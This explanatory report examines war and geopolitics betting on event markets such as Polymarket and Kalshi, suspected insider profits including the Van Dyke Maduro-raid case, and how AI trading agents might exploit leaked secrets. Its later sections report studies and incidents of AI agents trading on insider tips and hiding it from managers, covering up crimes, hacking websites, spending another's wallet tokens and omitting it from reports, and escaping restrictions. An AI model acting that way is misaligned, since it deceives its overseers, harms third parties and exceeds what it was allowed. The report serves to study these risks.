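# Could AI agents profit from geopolitical crises through event markets, and make them worse?

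## How does a bet on a war work, and where do AI agents come in?

An event market, or prediction market, is an exchange where people trade contracts on whether something will happen, such as an election win, an interest rate cut or an air strike. Forecasters like the idea because a trader who knows something can profit by betting on it, and the bet moves a price that everyone can see. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a market of this kind for crises in the Middle East. *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets* (Lazarus) describes how critics in Congress saw the project as a "federal betting parlor" for terrorism and assassination, and how Congress cancelled it just before it opened. Private companies have since offered the public contracts on coups, ceasefires and invasions. AI programs trade on these markets too, and the worry is that one could profit from a crisis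 and have a reason to make it worse.

### From purchase to payout

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. For example, a contract might cover whether country A will carry out an air strike on country B before 31 March. Someone who buys a "Yes" share at 40 cents makes 60 cents if the strike happens and loses the 40 cents if it does not. A "No" share pays out if there is no strike by the deadline. The price is a rough guide to the event's probability, and Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the usual reading, in which 40 cents means a 40% chance. The reading is only approximate because traders tend to overpay a little for unlikely outcomes, according to research on the US exchange Kalshi summarised in the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket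 Political Markets* (2026).

Traders set the price themselves, without a bookmaker. They post the prices at which they will buy or sell and the number of shares they want to trade, and the list of these offers is called the order book. When one trader will pay 40 cents for "Yes" and another will pay 60 cents for "No", together they put up the dollar that the winner collects. The winner's profit is therefore the loser's stake minus the exchange's fee. A large order takes the cheapest offers first and then more expensive ones, so a buyer who wants many shares pays a rising price and attracts notice. Traders can also sell their shares before the outcome is decided, as soon as the price has moved far enough.

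Suppose a trader pays p for a share and believes the true probability is q. The trader gains 1 − p with probability q and loses p with probability 1 − q, so the expected profit per share is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

If "Yes" costs 10 cents, $1,000 buys 10,000 shares. A trader who agrees with the 10% chance implied by the price expects to break even before fees and lose slightly after them. One who has studied the region and puts the chance at 30% expects to make 20 cents a share, or $2,000 in all, although the actual result will be either a gain of $9,000 or, more likely, a loss of $1,000. Someone who has seen the order for the strike might put the chance at 95% and expect to make 85 cents a share, or $8,500 on the same $1,000 stake.

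Knowledge earns most where the price is low, because the expected return on each dollar staked is (q − p)/p. Narrow questions therefore attract anyone with inside knowledge. Polymarket, the best-known exchange for war bets, has been offering narrower ones. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 Polymarket contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. When the contract named a single day, "Yes" cost 10 cents on average, and a winning $1,000 bet made about $9,000. When the window was longer than a week, "Yes" averaged 43 cents and the same bet made $1,325. A well-read outsider may guess that an attack is coming this month, but picking the day is much harder without access to the people planning it.

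### Who decides that the event happened

Resolution is the decision on whether a contract's event happened, which determines who gets paid. The contract's rules name a resolution source, such as a map, a news report, a sensor or an official statement. Football results are seldom hard to resolve, but events in a war often are. One government may announce a strike that the other denies, or air defences may bring down a drone just short of the border. Troops may land for two hours and leave, which may or may not count as an invasion. Careful rules settle some of these cases in advance, but cannot cover them all.

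Kalshi decides outcomes itself, under its published rules. Polymarket's international platform has relied on an outside system, UMA. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. If nobody objects within a set time, the answer stands and the contracts pay out. Anyone who objects must also put down a deposit. If the dispute persists, holders of UMA's digital token vote on it, with votes weighted by holdings, and the losing side of the dispute forfeits its deposit. Anonymous token-holders can therefore decide whether an attack took place for the purposes of the bet, and they may have money on the answer.

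A "Yes" share wins when the accepted record shows that the event happened, which gives traders a reason to tamper with the record as well as with the event. The market also closes some time after the event. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective describes high-frequency traders who profit from that delay by buying shares whose price does not yet reflect the news.

### Where people place these bets

Polymarket operates two exchanges. The international platform settles its trades on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. Customers trade from wallets, which are blockchain accounts that hold and send digital money. The ledger shows every bet a wallet makes but not who owns the wallet. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of event contracts, does not supervise this platform. It fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 and required it to keep Americans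 out, which Polymarket has not fully managed to do. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, relays a report that the CFTC has reopened an inquiry into American access. Polymarket US is a separate, newer exchange for American customers, which the CFTC does supervise.

Kalshi also operates under the CFTC. It identifies its customers, and outsiders can see its order book but not whose orders are in it. An investigator at Kalshi can therefore start from a name, while one looking at Polymarket's international platform has a complete history of bets but must find out who placed them. The open ledger also lets strangers look for wallets that trade as if their owners had inside knowledge, and copy them. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, some AI bots exist to do this.

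Most betting on war happens on the international platform, partly because US law lets the CFTC block contracts on war, terrorism and assassination. The platform handled 74.3% of all political trading in one week of summer 2026, when its customers were betting on a US invasion of Iran and on ceasefires, according to *Weekly Prediction Markets Volume Falls Below $10B For First Time Since June* by DeFi Rate, a commercial site that tracks these exchanges.

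### How much money is involved

Trading volume on prediction markets has grown so fast that a total means little without its month. Dune's *Prediction Markets* puts volume on the major platforms at under $100 million a month at the start of 2024 and over $13 billion in November 2025. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports a record $123.6 billion for October 2026, citing the venture-capital firm a16z crypto. November was probably higher. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trading Volume by Week or Category* (2026) reports that Polymarket's international platform traded $4.8 billion that month, 3.0% of the industry's volume, which implies a total of around $160 billion.

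These sums count every contract at its $1 face value, whatever the buyer paid. Traders spent $22.7 billion in October, an average of 18 cents a contract. Parlays explain much of the difference. A parlay joins several outcomes and pays only if all of them come true. It often sells for a few cents but counts as a full dollar in the total. By Gouker's figures, parlays made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in the third quarter. Wash trading, in which traders deal with themselves, can also inflate volume. DeFi Rate cites a Columbia University estimate that it made up about a quarter of Polymarket's historical volume.

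Most of the money in event markets is bet on sport. Pew Research Center found that sport accounted for 80% of trading on Kalshi and 39% on Polymarket's international platform between July 2024 and the spring of 2026. Monthly trading on the two companies' exchanges rose from $26 billion to $53 billion over the summer, and *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of that rise to sport. In one week during the World Cup, only $3.6 billion of the $14.4 billion traded was not on sport, according to a16z crypto's *Charts*. By November, sport's share of trading on Polymarket's international platform had reached 65%.

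The amount bet on geopolitics is harder to estimate because sources define the category differently. The highest short-term figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026), which covers the week the United States and Israel struck Iran.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Corruption Data Collective | Settled Polymarket contracts on military and defence matters ($1.91 billion) and foreign affairs ($740 million) | January 2021 to mid-March 2026 | $2.65 billion, 4.9% of all wagers |
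| Bloomberg Government | Polymarket wagers on geopolitics, from user-compiled data | Week to 1 March 2026 | $425 million, 18% of the site's total |
| DeFi Rate | Polymarket contracts in the category "World" | 30 October to 28 November 2026 | $138 million, about 2.5% of the platform's total |
| Lazarus | "Geopolitical prediction markets", with no definition | Since 2022 | More than $1 billion |

Lazarus's figure must rest on a narrow definition or older data, because the military contracts counted by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective alone come to almost twice as much. At the other extreme, *Prediction markets top $20 billion in monthly volume* (2026) reported that geopolitics drove most trading in early 2026, but TRM Labs, the blockchain-analysis firm behind that finding, had grouped geopolitics with US politics and macroeconomics.

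DeFi Rate's figure is currently the best guide to an ordinary month. It is less than a tenth of one per cent of the industry's volume, though it leaves out any war contracts on other exchanges. Ordinary months are little help in estimating how much people trade during a crisis, as the Iran week shows. DeFi Rate's daily totals for that week add up to $2.4 billion, the same figure Bloomberg Government gives for the whole site, so the two sources seem to count in the same way. If they do, traders put three times as much on geopolitics in one week of war as in thirty quiet days in the autumn.

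Volume also overstates what anyone could win, because the same share may change hands many times. Open interest, the value of the contracts still awaiting resolution, is a better measure of the money at stake. On 29 November it was $320 million across Polymarket's whole international platform, spread over a very large number of contracts. Even a trader who knew the outcome in advance could win only what others had staked on the opposite side. The suspected insider wins that Lazarus describes are consistent with this limit, at roughly $400,000 to $550,000 each.

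### What an agent adds

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out many steps towards a goal with tools such as web search, code and a trading account. A trading agent might read news in a dozen languages, estimate q for several hundred contracts, compare each estimate with p, send orders through the exchange's programming interface and start again a minute later. On a blockchain platform it can also hold the money, because any person or program with a wallet's key can move the funds. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reported a surge in AI trading bots on Polymarket in early 2026. Most of this trading is presumably harmless, and an agent that interprets public news well makes the odds more accurate.

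How dangerous a misuse is depends a good deal on who is behind the agent. Someone may be using the agent as a tool for a misuse they have already decided on. Or the owner may have asked only for profit, and the agent does something the owner never requested and might have forbidden. Or nobody may be in charge of the agent, because its owner lost control of it, forgot about it or released it deliberately. The threat of prosecution can deter someone who misuses an agent deliberately, but it works less well on an owner who did not know what the agent was doing. If nobody is in charge, only the exchanges, computing companies and other businesses the agent has to deal with can stop it.

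The simplest misuse is trading on leaked intelligence, and the example of the 95% trader above shows how the profit is calculated. The culprit is usually an insider, someone who trades on important information that the public does not have and that the trader has a duty not to use. A staff officer might tell an agent the date of a raid and ask which contracts would pay best. The agent would save the officer effort, but the crime would be the same without it. An agent could also overstep its instructions. Suppose a defence contractor's finance team gives an agent a trading account and a profit target, and the agent can also search the company's files. It finds a deployment schedule and buys contracts based on it. No employee decided to leak a secret, but the trade has moved a public price that a foreign intelligence service can watch. An agent with nobody in charge would have to find or buy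 leaked material for itself, and it would have no career or liberty to lose by using it.

A bet can also reward an act that makes a crisis worse. The holder of those 10,000 shares gains $9,000 if the event happens, even if the holder caused it. Someone who buys N shares at price p, and can raise the event's probability from p to q at a cost of c, expects to profit if N(q − p) > c. No sum on these markets would cover the cost of a war, but a forged report of an explosion costs almost nothing and may move the price and influence the people who believe it. A person could order an agent to forge the report, or to put up money that rewards somebody else for acting. An agent that already holds a losing position and has access to social media accounts might decide to forge a report on its own, if it has been told to make a profit and little else. If that agent had no owner, nobody would be there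 to notice and stop it.

A self-funding agent earns enough to cover its running costs, including computing. Suppose those costs are $50 a day and the agent makes 5 cents, after fees, on each dollar it stakes. It then needs to stake $1,000 a day, which is about sixteen trades of Polymarket's average size. Earning that margin is the hard part, because fees alone came to $647 million in October, according to Basis Desk, or nearly 3 cents for every dollar that traders spent. Such an agent doesn't have to bet on war, and sport offers it far more people to trade against. A hobbyist whose bot covers its own server bill has done no harm, but an agent that is told to break even and fails to do so has a motive to look for surer bets, and the surest ones depend on secrets or on events that it can influence. An agent with nobody in charge needs some kind of income to keep running, since no one else is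 paying for its computers.

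## How much have insiders already earned from war markets?

In December 2026 a federal court in Manhattan chose a jury for the first American trial over insider trading on an event market. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a 38-year-old special forces master sergeant, of making $409,881 by betting on a raid he had helped plan. His alleged trades are better documented than those of any other suspected insider. Estimates of insiders' total earnings run into the millions of dollars, but they are based on betting patterns, some of which would appear even if nobody had cheated.

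### The soldier who bet on his own raid

The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market Bets* (April 2026) gives the prosecution's account. Around 8 December 2025, Van Dyke began work on Operation Absolute Resolve, the mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He had signed agreements never to reveal classified information about military operations. He opened a Polymarket account on 26 December and started betting the next day. He made about thirteen bets, all on "Yes", on four questions: whether, by 31 January, US forces would be in Venezuela, Maduro would be out of power, the United States would invade, and President Trump would invoke war powers. US forces seized Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January.

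Van Dyke took most of the money out of his account that same day. Journalists and social media users soon noticed the odd trading in Maduro contracts, and on 6 January he asked Polymarket to delete the account. He said he had lost access to his email address, a claim prosecutors say was false. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) notes that he placed the bets on Polymarket's international platform, which the company was supposed to keep closed to Americans.

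The indictment puts the stake at $33,934 and the last bet on 2 January, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). The Justice Department's release gives a slightly lower stake, $33,034, and dates the last bet to 26 January, which must be a mistake because Maduro had by then been in American custody for three weeks.

Nearly all of his profit came from one contract, "Maduro out by January 31". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* (2026) puts his holding at a little over 436,000 shares, bought at an average of about 7.4 cents. They cost 436,000 × $0.074, or about $32,300, and were worth $436,000 once Maduro was out, a gain of about $403,700. That leaves only about $6,000 from the other three contracts. His total profit was about twelve times his stake.

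Van Dyke could not be certain the raid would go ahead on time, because presidents cancel raids and bad weather delays them. But even if he thought the mission had only a 50% chance of going ahead and succeeding by the end of January, his expected profit on the main contract would have been 436,000 × (0.50 − 0.074), or about $186,000. He also could not know whether Polymarket would count the raid as an invasion. According to Morrison Foerster, he sold his contracts on invasion and war powers after the news broke, without waiting to find out.

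Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. The court picked the jury on 7 December, and opening statements were due to begin the next day, according to *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet on Nicolás Maduro's ouster* (Fisher, 2026). He faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The CFTC is suing him separately for the profits, a fine and a permanent trading ban.

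Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the contracts are not "swaps", which the Commodity Exchange Act covers. The judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground but left the question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). The lawyers also intend to argue that few people regarded such betting by soldiers as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to restrict that argument unless Van Dyke can show that he knew of other soldiers' bets when he made his own. His lead lawyer, Mark Geragos, has said that classified evidence will derail the case because, according to Good Morning America, he thinks prosecutors must prove who was in the White House Situation Room and who decided on the capture. Prosecutors respond that "the defendant's crime is not novel" and that he promised to keep information secret and used it to make money.

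### Other suspected insiders

In February 2026 Israeli authorities announced charges against an army reservist and a civilian over bets on the June 2025 strikes on Iran. They allege that the reservist learned of the plans through military service and that the two used them to bet on Polymarket. The charges include bribery and security offences. Press reports put the winnings at roughly $150,000, much less than Van Dyke's. Van Dyke allegedly held the secret and placed the bets himself. The arrangement in the Israeli case matters more than the sum, because when one person supplies the secret and another trades on it, checking the trader's job will not reveal the inside access.

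CBS has reported on a set of linked accounts that made a larger profit, $2.4 million, and won 98% of their bets. That win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prices they paid. Someone who buys only shares at 95 cents should win about 95% of the time and make 5 cents on each winning share. If the linked accounts paid 10 or 20 cents, luck is unlikely to explain a 98% record, unless most of the bets depended on the same few events, so that one good guess could have won dozens of them.

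These three cases add up to about $3 million, and less than $600,000 of that has led to charges.

### Counting the winners and the losers

Cases in the news are a poor basis for a general estimate because reporters look for accounts that won. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted losing bets as well. Its April 2026 study covered all 435,672 markets that Polymarket had settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The group sorted the markets by subject and picked out longshots, which it defined as bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. It combined purchases that one wallet made within an hour into a single bet at the average price. That left 66,425 longshots from 10,944 wallets.

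If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of such bets should win. Across all markets, 14% won, compared with 25% in politics and 52% in military markets. The overall and politics figures imply a win rate of about 9% outside politics.

| Who or what decides the outcome | Longshot bets that won | Money staked on those winning bets |
|---|---|---|
| Voters or the polled public | 23.5% | $19.3 million |
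| One politician, by speaking or turning up | 14.7% | $0.4 million |
| A government, army, central bank or other institution | 27.6% | $15.3 million |
| Military and defence matters alone (part of the row above) | 51.8% | $9.3 million |

The researchers expected the most leaks from institutions, where many people learn of a decision before the public does. The win rates support this mainly for military contracts, which raise the institutional average to 27.6%. Bets on other institutional decisions, such as interest rates and cabinet appointments, must have won less often than that. Their win rate is little different from that for elections, in which hardly anyone can know the result in advance.

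The buyers who spent the $9.3 million paid 35 cents or less per share, so their shares were worth at least $26.6 million at resolution. If they all held until then, they gained at least $17 million in total. That rough figure includes the winnings of lucky and skilful traders along with any insiders, and it doesn't subtract the losses on longshot bets that failed.

The researchers found a second clue in the timing of the bets. They divided the last twelve hours before each military market closed into two-hour blocks, and winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six blocks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they counted back from the moment Polymarket resolved the market, and some of the late winners may have traded on early news reports after the event but before the resolution.

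They avoided that problem in a closer look at the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites on Saturday 21 June 2025 by removing every bet made after the strike. Polymarket had contracts on whether the United States would attack by Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday or Monday. The Thursday and Friday contracts, on which "Yes" lost, had a single longshot bet on "Yes". The other three had nineteen, worth $164,292 in total, most of them placed in the hours before the bombs fell. Prices on all three contracts jumped in that period. Eight wallets placed the winning longshots and made $1.8 million between them, and one of the eight made nearly $500,000.

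Four of the eight had also put at least 99% of their purchases on the winning side and sold almost nothing before the end. Most traders who see a share rise from 10 cents to 90 sell at least some, in case the event doesn't happen. Holding on suggests confidence, though a gambler may do the same. Public news made an attack plausible that week, since Israel was already bombing Iran. The hour of the attack was much harder to guess, because the Air Force sent decoy bombers in another direction and the real ones were stealth aircraft that needed no visible build-up nearby.

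### The 152 wallets

A second study, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, published in August 2026, tried to separate insiders from professional traders. It covers 78,496 longshot bets by 12,355 wallets in markets settled up to 5 May. It uses the term "Orcas" for wallets that bet on only one or two kinds of market and won at least 75% of their longshots. The 152 Orcas in military markets had won more than $8 million, an average of about $53,000 each.

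The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's accompanying press release, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, offers further signs that these traders were insiders. They earned an average return of 132%, while high-volume traders lost 2% and partly automated wallets lost 1%. They staked more on each longshot than the other two groups did. More than half placed their first longshot bet within two days of opening an account, as Van Dyke allegedly did.

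The return adds almost nothing to the case, because the selection rule more or less guarantees it. Take a wallet that places equal bets at 35 cents, the highest price a longshot can have, wins 75% of them and holds its shares to the end. Each dollar staked buys 1/0.35 shares, so the average return is

0.75 ÷ 0.35 − 1 = 1.14, or 114%.

Any wallet that bought at lower prices or won more often had an even higher return. People who bet on wars by tossing coins would also show a return this large if the researchers kept only the winners.

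A fair number of these wallets could also have just been lucky. Someone who has made one longshot bet and won it has a perfect record and has bet on only one kind of market. If a thousand newcomers each make a single bet at 15 cents and the price is right, about 150 of them will end up with perfect records. Many will have opened their accounts that week to bet on a war in the news. The April study gives a better way to judge luck because it compares different kinds of political market. Among wallets that placed longshot bets on elections and opinion polls, 11% won at least 90% of them. In markets whose outcomes are decided by institutions, 18% did. If the election and poll markets show how often luck alone produces such a record, luck explains about 60% of the near-perfect wallets in the markets decided by institutions, and the remaining seven percentage points need another explanation.

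### How far luck and skill can explain the rest

The April study counted every longshot, won or lost, so its 52% win rate does not have this selection problem. But many of the bets depended on the same handful of wars, so they provide much less information than the same number of bets on separate wars would. The June 2025 attack, for example, settled three contracts at once and made all nineteen longshots winners.

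Suppose that the average longshot costs 20 cents and that prices are accurate, so 20% of longshots should win. Across a thousand independent events, a 52% win rate would be about 25 standard errors above that, too far to be chance. If the bets were instead spread equally over only ten events, the same win rate would mean that about five of them happened. The chance of five or more is about 3%, or 25% if the true probability of each event was 35%. There were surely more than ten separate events, since the study covers 2,270 military markets over five years. But betting was heaviest around a few episodes in 2025 and early 2026, so the effective number of events is far below the number of bets.

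Longshot bets on war may also have paid off because other traders misjudged the odds. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that longshot bets on Donald Trump did well in the 2024 presidential election because the market had underrated his chances. Nobody suspects that those bettors had inside knowledge of how 150 million people would vote. Traders may likewise have underestimated how readily the United States and Israel would use force in 2025 and 2026. Anyone who saw this sooner could have bought cheap "Yes" shares month after month without inside information. Other traders study public signs of military activity, such as the movements of tanker aircraft and warships or notices closing airspace, and some are very good at it.

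However, skill of that kind should leave a different record. A good analyst has reason to use the same account for many crises, and will lose a fair number of bets when a build-up comes to nothing. It is harder to see why such a person would open an account, stake tens of thousands of dollars on one operation within days and then stop. The August study also traced money to and from the suspected wallets. It found that their owners used well-known exchanges and cashed out into ordinary currency more than other longshot bettors did, which suggests that they were not regular cryptocurrency users. Beginners with large stakes and excellent timing could still be lucky gamblers. But if they were, there should also have been many unlucky ones, and there were few losing longshot bets to match the winning ones before the June 2025 attack.

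The data show fairly clearly that someone was buying underpriced military longshots too often, and in a few episodes at remarkably good moments, but not how much of the profit came from secrets. The $8 million is a reasonable central guess for insiders' profits on Polymarket up to May 2026. It includes the profits of some people who were lucky or clever, but omits insiders whose bets were too small or too expensive to count as longshots, and those who traded on other exchanges. It equals about 0.4% of the $1.9 billion bet on Polymarket's military contracts by March. That is a small loss for the market as a whole, but a payout of $400,000 is several years' pay for a sergeant.

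### Do insiders make the odds more accurate?

Some economists would let insiders trade. Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's cancelled market, has long argued that if a market is meant to produce accurate forecasts, the people who know most should be free to take part. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, similarly said in interviews in 2025 that it was good for people to have an edge in the market, though there had to be limits, and praised the platform for paying people to reveal what they know. The company has also defended its war contracts by saying that they give people under attack better answers about what is coming than television and social media do.

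In March 2026 Polymarket published rules that clarify its ban on trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and on trading by people who can influence the outcome. It has also increased its monitoring of suspicious trades since Van Dyke's arrest, according to ABC News.

The Van Dyke case gives little support to the argument that insider trading makes the odds more accurate. He bought more than 436,000 shares over several days and still paid only 7.4 cents on average, so for most of that time the odds implied about a one-in-fourteen chance of Maduro's removal. Because large orders drive up the price, an insider has good reason to buy quietly and keep the forecast wrong for as long as possible. In the standard economic model of insider trading, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, the informed trader spreads out trades in this way, so the price reflects the private information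 only gradually.

Insiders' profits come from other traders. Van Dyke's $409,881 came from people who had sold him "Yes" shares or bought "No". David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (2026), calls this "patently unfair", because those people reasonably believed that the odds favoured them. Insider trading can also make markets less accurate. Professionals who continually offer to buy and sell will protect themselves against better-informed customers by quoting worse prices or avoiding war contracts, and a market with fewer traders produces poorer forecasts when no insider is trading.

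Suppose all the same that insiders do move the odds, as someone seems to have done in the hours before the June 2025 attack. For an interest rate decision an early warning does little harm. A raid depends on surprise, and a price that tells a family in Tehran to leave the city also tells an air-defence crew to stay awake. The warning does not have to be reliable to be useful. Say that a commander puts the chance of an attack tonight at 5%, and that a sharp jump in the odds is ten times as common on the night of an attack as on other nights. After seeing such a jump, the commander should raise the estimate to

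(0.05 × 10) ÷ (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) ≈ 34%,

which is ample reason to put the radar crews on alert. Whether Iran was watching Polymarket that night is not publicly known. Professional traders and bots certainly were, and by copying the suspected insiders they made the signal louder. Szakonyi compares the effect to a classified briefing "being live streamed and reshared by the biggest accounts".

### Coups and share prices

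Secrets of this kind affected market prices long before anyone could bet directly on a war. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011), the economists Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu studied companies that had lost property to foreign governments during the Cold War and stood to get it back if a CIA-backed coup succeeded. The targets included the governments of Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and Chile. The economists used declassified records to identify the days when American officials secretly authorised each operation, then checked whether the companies' shares outperformed the rest of the market on the days that followed, while the plans were still secret.

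Shares in companies whose assets a government had fully nationalised gained an average of 9% over the four days after a coup was secretly authorised, beyond what the wider market would predict, and more than 13% over sixteen days. The secret authorisations accounted for more of the total rise than the coups themselves did. Shares did not respond to the operations against Cuba, which were badly run and widely publicised. That fits the idea that traders were acting on credible private information rather than a general hope of regime change. Share prices cannot identify the buyers, and the study covers few coups, so it has a small-sample problem similar to that of the Polymarket data.

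The gains were small by the standards of event markets. A Cold War official who knew about a planned coup had to find a company it would help, and that company's share price also depended on things like harvests, debts and the price of copper. An event contract pays out based only on whether the event happens. If Van Dyke had put his $33,934 into a share that rose 9%, he would have made about $3,050.

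## Could an AI agent turn leaked intelligence into money?

Van Dyke allegedly did every step himself, from learning of the raid to placing the bets. An AI agent can already do most of the work after the first step. The agents in *Prediction Arena* (2026), a test of AI models as traders, looked up news on the web and bought contracts on Kalshi. On Polymarket they also had to search the whole site for markets worth trading. Such an agent would still need the secret. An employer might give it access to confidential files, or it might take them without permission. It might also infer the secret from public clues, or copy the bets of people who seem to know it.

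### Secrets an employer hands over

Many AI office assistants can search a company's files, and some agents can trade. Robinhood, a large American broker, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts (Galanis, 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). An agent that can do both could find a deployment schedule and a contract on the same event. Whether it would then bet depends on the model, and researchers have studied that choice in simulations since 2023.

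Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed the original test in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023). A model manages a firm's share portfolio and receives a private tip that two companies are about to merge. It must decide whether to trade, then explain its decision to a manager. The researchers do not tell it to use the tip or to hide having used it.

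*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reran the scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The study varied the pressure on the firm, the risk of getting caught and the instructions, which ranged from "ethical" to "ruthless", and ran each combination a hundred times. Single agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. About nine in ten of those that traded hid the reason in their report, and nearly all of those kept hiding it when the manager asked them directly.

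Teams of three agents, which split the work into gathering information, recommending a trade and deciding, used the tip in 68.2% of runs, and in 95.6% when the scenario put survival at stake. Teamwork may not explain the whole difference from single agents, because the first agent's role included passing on private as well as public signals. The finding still matters for companies that divide work among several agents, since the agent that places the trade may receive a secret as an ordinary recommendation from another agent.

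These rates are weak evidence of how the best current models would behave, because the seven models came from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, well behind the frontier, and the scenario gave them a valuable secret directly. The rates also changed with training. After Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved trading, single agents used the tip in 24% of runs and teams in 37%.

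Models have also misbehaved in other simulations. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested how they behave when a company's interests conflict with the law, and found agents that explicitly covered up fraud and violent crime. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had ten models earn points by choosing internet memes to post, including some that were abusive or false. When a model had to hit a target to stay in the game, the share of its choices that were harmful rose by about 15 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's share rose from 39% to 61%. It mentioned the harm every time it made a harmful choice without this pressure, but less than half the time under it. Posting an abusive meme is very different from betting on a stolen war plan, but an agent that had to earn its own running costs would be under similar pressure.

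### Secrets an agent takes

In 2026, agents broke rules in pursuit of ordinary goals. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. Agents have also broken rules while seeking information. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a September report by the nonprofit Transluce, which found that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete basic research tasks.

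In June an OpenAI research model working on a trading app spent tokens from somebody else's wallet, the one in Grigera Naón's headline. The model needed the tokens to pay fees on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain and could not get free ones. Its logs show that it considered whether it had permission and decided that the spending was acceptable because the wallet's access phrase was already public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later in an audit. An agent that came across a troop schedule in an unprotected folder could reason in much the same way that the file was open to anyone and that reading it took nothing from anybody.

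Two better-known cases are weaker evidence because the agents had been assigned hacking tasks. In July, OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left each other messages containing passwords and methods of attack, so one agent could use material that another had stolen. Anthropic reports that its Claude models reached real systems during exercises whose instructions wrongly said that everything was simulated. SecurityWeek notes that in one of these cases, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its recorded reasoning. That looks more like a mistake about the limits of the task than a decision to ignore them.

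AI agents have so far hidden their actions only to a limited extent. The online catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, including five in which the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked closely. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs in any of the 25 cases, so routine checks could have caught them all. Those checks work only if somebody is running the agent and reading its logs.

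None of these incidents involved a war secret or a bet. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, describes a hypothetical agent that takes data from private company sites and trades on it. Doing the same with plans for a military raid would be harder. Governments keep most operational plans on networks cut off from the internet, so an agent would be more likely to find a supplier's paperwork. The agent would then have to recognise what the paperwork implied, judge that it was genuine, and find an open contract with enough money on the other side. Joseph Hall, a securities lawyer, asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could take the place of criminal intent if no person stood behind a financial crime.

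### Secrets in plain view

An agent can also try to infer a secret from public information. Human analysts have long done this, and an agent can read far more. In *PolyGnosis 2.0*, Wang, Xu and Xian (2026) built AI agents that combine Polymarket activity with world news. A monitor raises an alert when someone places a very large bet or a price jumps. The agents group the alerts by subject, search a database of global news coverage, and assess whether bettors and the press expect the same thing. Over five days in March 2026, the monitor raised 752 alerts, 451 of them about Iran.

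When the system analysed one subject at a time, its judgements matched those of professional traders about 80% of the time. A pass over a day's alerts took about six minutes and cost 12 cents. It did worst, at 71%, on comparing bettors' views with the press, and it tended to report that the two agreed even when its own earlier answers showed the opposite. This matters for finding leaks, because one sign of a leak is that bettors expect something the press does not. The system ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so a newer model might well do better.

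Wang and colleagues tested the agents' analysis rather than their trading, and scored it against traders' opinions instead of later events. The idea that an agent could combine scattered traces to predict the night of a covert raid is still conjecture. Militaries also plant false traces, such as the decoy bombers of June 2025, which would have misled an agent that followed them.

### Reading a secret from a price

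A price can reveal a secret if someone who knows it has been trading. Galanis tested whether AI agents could recover private information from prices. Three agents took turns trading a contract on whether a company's profits would pass a threshold. The answer depended on three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and each agent privately learned one or two of them.

In the easiest version, the contract paid out if at least two of the facts were true, and each agent knew one. Suppose the first agent learns that its fact is true. The chance that at least one of the other two is also true is

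1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75,

so the agent should buy until the price reaches 75 cents. Had its fact been false, both of the others would have had to be true, and the right price would have been 25 cents. The second agent sees 75 cents and can infer what the first one knows. If its own fact is also true, the contract is certain to pay, and it should buy until the price is close to $1.

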